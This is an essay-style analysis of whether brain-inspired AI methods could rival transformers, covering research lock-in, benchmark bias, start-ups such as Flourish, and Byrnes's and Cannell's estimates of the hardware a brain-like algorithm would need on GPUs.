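Those data end more than two years before ChatGPT was released. In 2023 Rajiv Movva and colleagues analyzed 16,979 papers on language models and found that about half of that year's first authors had come from other parts of computer science. Industry's share of the papers fell in 2023, largely because Google and other big companies published less. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) also reports that universities are becoming more prominent alongside industry.

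These counts show that researchers moved toward language models, but they are a poor measure of whether the methods narrowed. Mamba-3, SpikingBrain and HRM-Text are all language models, and a paper about any of them would add to the total. The counts also exclude research that companies keep secret.

### Where the people and computers went

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known figures on industry's share of AI resources. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Given industry's spending since then, universities are unlikely to have regained the lead in computing.

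The concentration of researchers and funding on language models matters most for large-scale experiments. A university can afford to train a model with a billion weights, such as HRM-Text, which cost about $1,472 to train. It can't easily test whether the same design still works with 100 billion weights, and companies with the hardware to do so need a reason to use it on someone else's idea.

Klinger and colleagues cite economic models that explain why companies and researchers might neglect alternatives even if they know better. Someone who keeps developing an unpopular method alone gives up the time and career prospects, but everybody benefits from having that alternative if the popular method fails. Competing firms also tend to choose the research with the quickest return.

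### The benchmark lottery

Researchers then judge new methods by tests that were developed alongside the popular methods. In the Google paper *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method can look superior because it suits the chosen tests. They recalculated the average scores of over 55 language models, most of them transformers, on subsets of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

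Benchmark tasks can also favor a whole class of models. In GLUE, an earlier benchmark, seven of the eight tasks require a model to judge how two texts relate. Attention compares every word in one text with every word in the other, so transformers have an advantage that may have little to do with understanding language in general. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged different designs, such as convolutional networks for language, but they didn't test this.

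Researchers can't easily avoid a benchmark they dislike, because reviewers often object that a method was "not evaluated on X or Y dataset". Dehghani and colleagues found that all the papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models used GLUE.

Popular methods also benefit from more tuning. Many people look for better settings for them, and later papers copy those settings. Most follow-ups to the Vision Transformer, a transformer for images, even started from its published weights. A new method has to compete with all this accumulated work, and early comparisons can be misleading. One study found predictive coding far behind backpropagation on a certain kind of network, but a version of it called ePC later matched backpropagation on that kind of network.

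But the choice of benchmark can also favor a challenger. Dehghani and colleagues call it "rigging the lottery" when a field has no agreed tests and researchers pick the ones that suit their models. Brain-inspired AI is open to the same criticism, since HRM and BDH-CQ became known for their results on grid puzzles and much of the work on local learning rules uses small images.

### Do researchers simply follow results?

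One objection to the lock-in explanation is that researchers chose transformers because transformers kept getting better. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, agree with Sutton that general methods that use more computation work best where data is plentiful. Researchers can also change direction. Recurrent layers with linear updates went from a specialist topic to most of the layers in Kimi K3 within a few years, despite the work already put into tuning full attention.

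Steady improvement doesn't prove that the best method has won. Saphra and colleagues describe how statistical translation, which used tables of phrases instead of neural networks, dominated its field for about a decade. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed that its accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the training text doubled, up to more than a trillion words. Other researchers despaired, as many did after ChatGPT.

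Translation researchers had tried adding neural networks to their systems by 2006, but the idea caught on only around 2014, when GPUs had made such networks much more practical. By 2016 neural systems were winning the annual translation contests, and Google Translate switched to them that year. Anyone judging neural translation by its 2010 results would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't worth the effort.

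The same history should make supporters of brain-like methods cautious. Researchers had also proposed translation systems built on grammar and meaning, but these lost to another general method that made good use of computation.

Giving a neglected method equal treatment could separate the two readings. If lock-in was the problem, the method should keep gaining on transformers as people tune it, but if researchers left because it was worse, the gap should stop closing. A fair test would choose the benchmarks in advance and give each method the same number of trial runs. The comparisons in Olmo Hybrid and HRM-Text come fairly close, but the transformer still benefited from years of earlier work on its settings. It would also help to know whether researchers abandoned a method before or after it lost a fair comparison. Researchers published many variants of capsule networks before tests exposed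 the method's main faults, which suggests that it declined because of its results rather than neglect.

### Flourish and its fruit-fly claim

Some investors are now betting against scaling. The largest recent investment in copying the brain went to Flourish, a New York start-up that raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in June 2026. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, provided about a fifth of the money, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). Flourish's founders include Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier created Internet Explorer, and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams.

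Flourish wants to find design principles in the brain's wiring and turn them into algorithms. It is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. One focus will be cortical columns, groups of neurons that many scientists think are basic processing units of the cortex. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it plans to offer a model for consumer devices that keeps learning after its initial training.

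The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that Flourish is developing architectures for existing and future chips, not its own chips, although Deutscher adds that Flourish is talking to a chipmaker about a processor that can run its model. If the architectures suit GPUs, Flourish would benefit from the data centers that companies have already built.

Flourish's target is 20 to 50 watts, but it hasn't yet shown a working system that matches its ambitions, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). Phones already run small language models on less power than that, so the target means little unless the company says what its model should be able to do. Flourish also says that a server GPU uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain. That is roughly the ratio of their power draws, about 600 watts to 20, and doesn't account for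 how much work each does. Subutai Ahmad estimates that a GPU system with as many weights as the neocortex has connections would draw a megawatt, which would make the gap about 50,000 times.

The technology site i-SCOOP writes that Flourish co-founder Joshua Vogelstein co-authored a paper showing that a fruit fly's neural network is "roughly ten times ...". The paper is almost certainly *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), and its tenfold figure is about accuracy after little training. *Biological Processing Units* doesn't measure energy use or computing time.

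Yu and colleagues took the complete wiring diagram of a fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, and used it as the fixed core of a recurrent network. Training changed only the parts that feed information into this core and read the answer out. The network solved about 60% of chess puzzles after training on 10,000 games, "nearly 10x better" than transformers of any size trained on the same number of games. With 100 times as many games, it solved only 63%.

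The chess network's performance may not come from the fly wiring. A trained component first turned each position into a graph that marked the possible moves, captures and defenses, which a transformer has to compute itself. Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the chess test with a randomly wired core, but they did include one in their image tests, where the fly wiring scored 58% on CIFAR-10 and the random version 52%. Cireşan and colleagues had passed 80% on the same images in 2011. Another co-author worked at Catalio, an investment firm that later invested in Flourish.

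*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, October 2026) gives more careful evidence that the wiring matters. Cho, Kang and Kim used the wiring of an adult fly and trained one number per connection. They compared it with shuffled versions that kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. The real wiring scored 92.8% on an addition task, compared with 67.9% for the shuffled versions, and 61.6% on a small language task, compared with 44.2%. The pattern of connections therefore seems to help, at least on these tasks.

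*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network based on fly circuits that sorted real images of skin diseases into 22 classes with 63.8% accuracy. That is still far from an efficient alternative to the transformer, because the task was narrow and accuracy doesn't measure how much computation a network needs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that researchers trained a network wired like a worm's brain to control a simulated fly's body. Good performance alone therefore can't show that a network has captured how a particular brain works.

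### Other bets, and how large they are

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October 2026, after raising $180 million in January. It aims to train AI with less data and computation, and has no product yet. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the laboratory is writing its own version of the software that runs NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA is one of its investors. The article also lists AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, which raised about $1 billion in March, and Mirendil, which raised $200 million in June.

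Unconventional AI is the clearest bet on new hardware. Its founder, Naveen Rao, raised $475 million at a $4.5 billion valuation in December 2025 to build a computer for AI that is as energy-efficient as biology.

These five companies have raised about $3.4 billion, less than 0.5% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Only two of the five, Flourish and Unconventional AI, take the brain's efficiency as their model, and together they have raised $975 million.

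However, most of the big companies' money pays for machines that serve customers, and testing an idea costs far less. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for V3's final training run. At that price, Flourish's $500 million would pay for about 90 runs if none of it went to salaries or microscopes. Flourish can therefore afford to test a promising method on a large model, and its harder problem is finding a method worth testing.

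## Whether an efficient brain-like algorithm could win on existing chips

If Flourish or another company found a method that needs far fewer operations than a transformer, it would probably try the method on GPUs first, because those are the chips it can rent. The method might run badly on them. Whether it would still be cheaper than a transformer depends on how many fewer operations it needs and how much less efficiently GPUs perform them.

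### The break-even condition

Let A be how many times fewer operations the method needs than a transformer of the same ability. Let H be its relative hardware penalty, which is its penalty on the chip divided by the transformer's. If the transformer takes time T, the new method takes

T × H / A

so it is cheaper only if A is greater than H.

Take H = 80, roughly the figure for a method that multiplies each weight by a single vector on an RTX 4090. With A = 10, the method takes 8 times as long as the transformer. With A = 1,000, it finishes 12.5 times sooner. (Transformers also fall short of peak speed. If the transformer's own penalty is 1.9, as in Google's test on TPUs, a method that runs 80 times below peak has an H of only about 42.)

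Small experiments are a poor guide to how efficient an algorithm will be at full scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10 when they tested them in small models. Much of the remainder comes from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A new method could therefore look ordinary in a university laboratory but be much more efficient than its rivals at full scale, or the reverse.

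H also changes as programmers tune their code. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that tuning for a particular set of chips can make a careless early program about 20 times faster. The gains then stop, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip. AI systems that write kernels should shorten this stage.

### Byrnes's estimate of what the brain needs

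No brain-like algorithm has a measured A anywhere near 100, so the argument that one could exist relies on the brain itself. Byrnes has argued in detail that matching the brain takes surprisingly little hardware. In January 2023 he gave 75% odds that one RTX 4090 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years refining the algorithm. He gave 85% odds that a 2033 gaming computer could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

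Byrnes starts his estimate of the brain's computation from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) every second and that imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes prefers the low end. He thinks that 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better figure than 10¹⁵ and that the average neuron fires closer to once every ten seconds than once a second. He also allows only 1 FLOP per signal, partly because one model of cortical neurons needs little more than logical ANDs and ORs. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly above the RTX 4090's peak of 8.3 × 10¹³.

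A separate estimate is not far off. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, puts the brain at about 20 trillion synaptic operations per second for each watt. At 20 watts, that makes 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. (The paper gives the number of synapses as 500 billion, but only 500 trillion produces this result.)

Byrnes's estimate of memory is more surprising, at about 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. He figures that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge that language models also have, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities. GPT-3 would take up about 100 gigabytes after compression, and he guesses that it knows 100 times as much of this material as any person. That tenth of the cortex would then hold about 1 gigabyte and the whole cortex about 10, or roughly 100 billion bits. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so they would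 store an average of about a thousandth of a bit each. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seems to him, if anything, too high.

The RTX 4090 can read memory at 1,008 gigabytes per second, so it can read 10 gigabytes about 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is plenty for a brain-like algorithm, because people clearly don't search their whole memory with every thought. For example, someone may need a hint before a painting reminds them of an old drawing.

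In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. That is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory can hold, but Byrnes did not change his odds.

### Copying neurons or copying the algorithm

Byrnes's case depends on the difference between simulating the brain and running the same algorithm in another form. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which gives the same answer but takes vastly longer. Byrnes thinks a program written for the chip might need about 100 times fewer operations than a simulation of neurons, though he says he offers no justification for this factor. He doesn't reduce the 10¹⁴ figure by it, so it serves as a safety margin.

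For example, on one theory the brain represents a thing by activating a random, sparse set of neurons from a large pool, but a program could give each thing a serial number instead. The brain also has to learn to detect edges separately in each small patch of the visual field, because a synapse in one place can't be reused in another. A convolutional network uses the same weights for every patch, which saves memory and suits a GPU.

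But vision takes up only about 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes admits that he has no equally tidy explanation for the rest.

### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has published his own estimates of the hardware that human-level AI would need, objected in the comments that a GPU reaches its peak speed only on dense matrix multiplication. He estimated that at most a tenth of the possible connections within a local area of cortex exist. A dense table for 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore need 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero, and updating it 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

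Skipping the zeros avoids most of that arithmetic but is limited by memory bandwidth. One brain produces one vector at a time, so the chip has to fetch a weight of about 1 byte for every signal. At 10¹⁴ signals per second, it needs 10¹⁴ bytes per second, but one RTX 4090 supplies 10¹².

The table turns both views into numbers of RTX 4090 cards. The last row assumes 1 byte per synapse for Cannell's view.

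| Limit | Byrnes | Cannell |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 1 card | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s if dense, about 1,200 cards |
| Memory bandwidth | 10 gigabytes read 100 times a second, 1 card | 10¹⁴ bytes per second, 100 cards |
| Memory size | 10 gigabytes, 1 card | 100 terabytes, about 4,200 cards |

Cannell agreed that the brain probably stores much less information than 10¹⁴ bytes, but said that this has little to do with the size of the circuit. In his view, a circuit that computes efficiently is never compact. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but it has to use all its weights to work out a single point. Looking the point up in a much larger table takes a few steps, and he argued that the brain resembles the table.

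### Testing the two positions

Byrnes replied that if the brain's bulky storage saved arithmetic, the brain should do more thinking per operation than a language model. He compared a forward and backward pass through GPT-3, which takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, with 0.3 seconds of work by a tenth of the cortex, which takes about 3 × 10¹². By this estimate, GPT-3 used about a tenth as many operations.

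Cannell's figure for GPT-3, 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for the forward and backward passes together, is too low. The model has 175 billion weights, so a forward pass alone takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹. He estimated the brain's figure at 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹², so with GPT-3's figure corrected, either one could be ahead by a factor of 3 or 4. The comparison can't settle the argument with that much uncertainty, and it also treats one GPT-3 token as equal to one human thought.

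The card's memory bandwidth is a better test. To do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s while reading 10¹² bytes per second, a program has to use each byte about 100 times. Byrnes suggests that the brain has 1,000 synapses per stored bit because it needs a separate copy of a piece of knowledge for every calculation that uses it. If the brain does those calculations at the same time, as it does across the visual field, a GPU can read the knowledge once and use it for all of them. But if the synapses do different jobs or act at different times, the GPU has to read memory again for each one, and Cannell's figure of 100 cards is about right.

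Byrnes could also be right if his factor of 100 holds. The algorithm would then need only 10¹² FLOP/s, which an RTX 4090 can just reach even when it uses each weight for only one vector.

So 75% looks too confident for one gaming card. The claim depends on either an unexplained factor of 100 or a kind of reuse that Byrnes can illustrate only from vision. His argument about bandwidth is sound for a compact model, though. Qwen3-8B, for example, takes up about 8 gigabytes at 1 byte per weight. The RTX 4090 could read all of it about 125 times a second and produce a token each time, whereas people speak at 100 to 300 words per minute, or 3 to 10 tokens per second by Olin-Ammentorp's figures. It is still unclear whether 10 gigabytes is enough memory for a mind.

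Cannell's numbers rule out running a brain-like algorithm on a gaming computer, but not in a data center. Another commenter, an AI accelerator engineer, estimated that the brain has 68 terabytes of weights and concluded that memory was the bottleneck. The engineer's proposed system used 960 A100 GPUs and would cost perhaps $50 million, which any large AI company could afford.

### Training on the same hardware

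Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, extended the guess from running such an AI to training it from scratch. He expects that something like one consumer gaming GPU could both train and run a human-level AI, and that training would take 1,000 times less computation than it did for language models in 2022.

The brain again gives a rough check. A person of about 30 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the brain has done about 10²³ FLOPs. Olin-Ammentorp puts the leading language models of 2025 at about 10²⁵. That makes A about 100. With H = 80, a method that copied the brain's operations one by one would be only slightly cheaper to train than those models. If Byrnes's factor of 100 holds, A rises to 10,000 and the method would be 125 times cheaper. (The comparison is loose, because a language model knows far more than a person, while a person needs far less data.)

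One RTX 4090 at peak speed would take about 38 years to do 10²³ FLOPs. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks. That would require about 1,000 cards, or 10 with his factor of 100, and in either case the cards would need to run near their peak speed.

Memory could be a bigger problem for training than for running the AI. Byrnes now accepts that a brain may need far more storage than it ever fills, because it must track many possible explanations, most of which turn out to be false. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, makes a similar, openly speculative proposal that networks with many more weights than they seem to need could learn to generalize as people do. If that is right, one card might run the finished AI in compressed form, but training it could take closer to Cannell's 100 terabytes.

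### Would somebody have found it already?

AI companies have strong reasons to look for an algorithm this good. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential are rarely invented long after they become possible, though he cites exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. His main evidence that such an algorithm remains to be found is that the human cortex exists and nobody can yet write a program that does what it does.

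Byrnes also compared the search with the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem unsolved since 1859 despite a $1 million prize. He argued that this showed only that the problem was hard, and that the proof might still be simple. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, which Anthropic then cut to 76,000. The outcome supports his analogy, since the long failure did not mean there was nothing to find. But he had also predicted that language models would help find a new paradigm only as ordinary tools, like PyTorch, and this proof makes that much harder to believe.

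Some readers of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that much better algorithms remain to be found. One pointed out that several alternatives, including Mamba, match the transformer but don't substantially beat it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might come from the whole approach, which is reasonable because all these models learn by backpropagation to predict text. Still, the best gains from new architectures so far are modest. Olmo Hybrid needed 35–49% fewer training tokens than its transformer counterpart, which puts A at no more than about 2.

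Past failure to find such an algorithm is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the necessary experiments were too expensive until recently. One reader estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly a human lifetime of computation, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Based on HRM-Text's training bill, the same amount would cost about $440,000, so the estimate is plausible. A well-funded start-up can now run dozens of experiments at that scale. Another reader was less hopeful because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't worked out the brain's core algorithm.

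Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), tries to put a date on the discovery. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. More exactly, the chance that it survives another s years is

t / (t + s)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same chances apply at about 5 and 16 years. Alexander thinks the next advance could come sooner, because the number of AI researchers keeps growing and AI can increasingly help with the research. But the rule uses no information about AI, and its estimates depend heavily on which past discoveries count as landmarks.

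Alexander also expects the leading laboratories to avoid risking a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have. A reader replying on Astral Codex Ten agreed that laboratories won't put their full research effort into finding a new paradigm until scaling stalls. This makes lock-in partly a matter of timing, since a good method could go unused for years and then get enormous resources within months.

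### The bar in late 2026

Byrnes argued in 2025 that language models would never reach superintelligence, however much companies improved them, because they get most of their ability from imitating human text. He thought this naturally limits them to what humans already know.

Their progress since then counts against that ceiling. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) dates a turning point to November 2025, when new models made coding agents, which had made frequent mistakes, reliable enough for daily use. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went beyond what people already knew. Mathematics and code are favorable cases because a computer can check the answers and training can reward correct ones. One of Byrnes's readers had suggested in 2025 that such training might let models solve problems that people could not.

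On December 4, 2026, Byrnes (2026) repeated in *My AGI safety research* that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. His test for human-level AI was also broader than mathematics and included founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. The past year doesn't refute his prediction, but it makes a plateau at human knowledge look unlikely in any field where a program can check results.

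Rivals also have to compete with language models that keep improving. Byrnes himself expects a new paradigm to get little attention or money until it can do things that language models can't, and that list has become much shorter. A rival could instead offer the same abilities at a lower price, but the price of language models is falling too. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that the computation needed to match an earlier model will fall about 20-fold in the next year, with a range of 2 to 200. At 20-fold a year, transformers would erase the 12.5-fold advantage from the first example in about ten months if the rival didn't improve. At 2-fold,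 it would take more than three and a half years. Some of these savings come from training on the output of stronger models, which a rival could also do.

The brain's low energy use is no longer a clear advantage for language either. A 20-watt brain that produces 3 to 10 tokens per second uses about 2 to 6 joules per token. Olin-Ammentorp reports that language models on an older NVIDIA chip use a similar amount or less, although some of these models are not much better than GPT-2.

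That leaves learning on the job as the most promising opening for a brain-like algorithm. People pick up a new task while doing it, whereas a company has to retrain a language model or put everything the model needs to know into the prompt. But GPUs are also least suited to brain-like methods here, because copies of an AI that keep changing their own weights can't share a batch. A designer could avoid most of this problem by keeping a large set of shared weights and letting each copy change only a few. Olin-Ammentorp notes that engineers can already adapt a language model by training 1% of its weights or less.

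### Installed GPUs as a reserve

A method that ran well on GPUs could spread very quickly because companies have already bought the GPUs. Alexander points out that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. A laboratory that found a new paradigm in 2030 could give it a huge amount of computation almost immediately. This assumes that the method runs on the laboratory's existing chips, since a new chip could take years to develop.

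*Foom & Doom 1* describes an extreme version, in which the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. The four largest spenders plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. If they spent half of that on accelerators at $40,000 each, they would get about 9 million. An H100 has about 3.3 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090, so if Byrnes is right that one such gaming card could run a human-level AI, one year's purchases could run about 30 million. On Cannell's view, each AI would need about 1,250 H100s just to hold its weights, so the same chips could run only about 7,000 AIs.

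Byrnes expects a sudden change. He thinks getting from a promising method to one far beyond human ability would take at most two years and at most 30 person-years of research. On his reading, transformers have become less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, not counting gains from better data, longer texts and tuning for particular chips. He takes this as evidence that a good method reaches its limits early. The record of brain-like methods suggests a slower pace. Predictive coding took eight years to match backpropagation on an 18-layer network, though few people worked on it.

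A large enough A would also let a method succeed first on existing chips and then on specialized ones, as deep networks did when they moved from gaming graphics cards to TPUs. With A = 1,000 and H = 80, the method would be 12.5 times cheaper on GPUs, and a chip designed for it could cut the cost by up to another factor of 80.

A method with A = 10 would lose to the transformer on GPUs, but a company could still test it there. Training it to match DeepSeek-V3's ability would cost about 8 times as much as DeepSeek's final training run, or roughly $45 million. That is slightly less than the $50–100 million that Etched gave as the cost of developing a chip.
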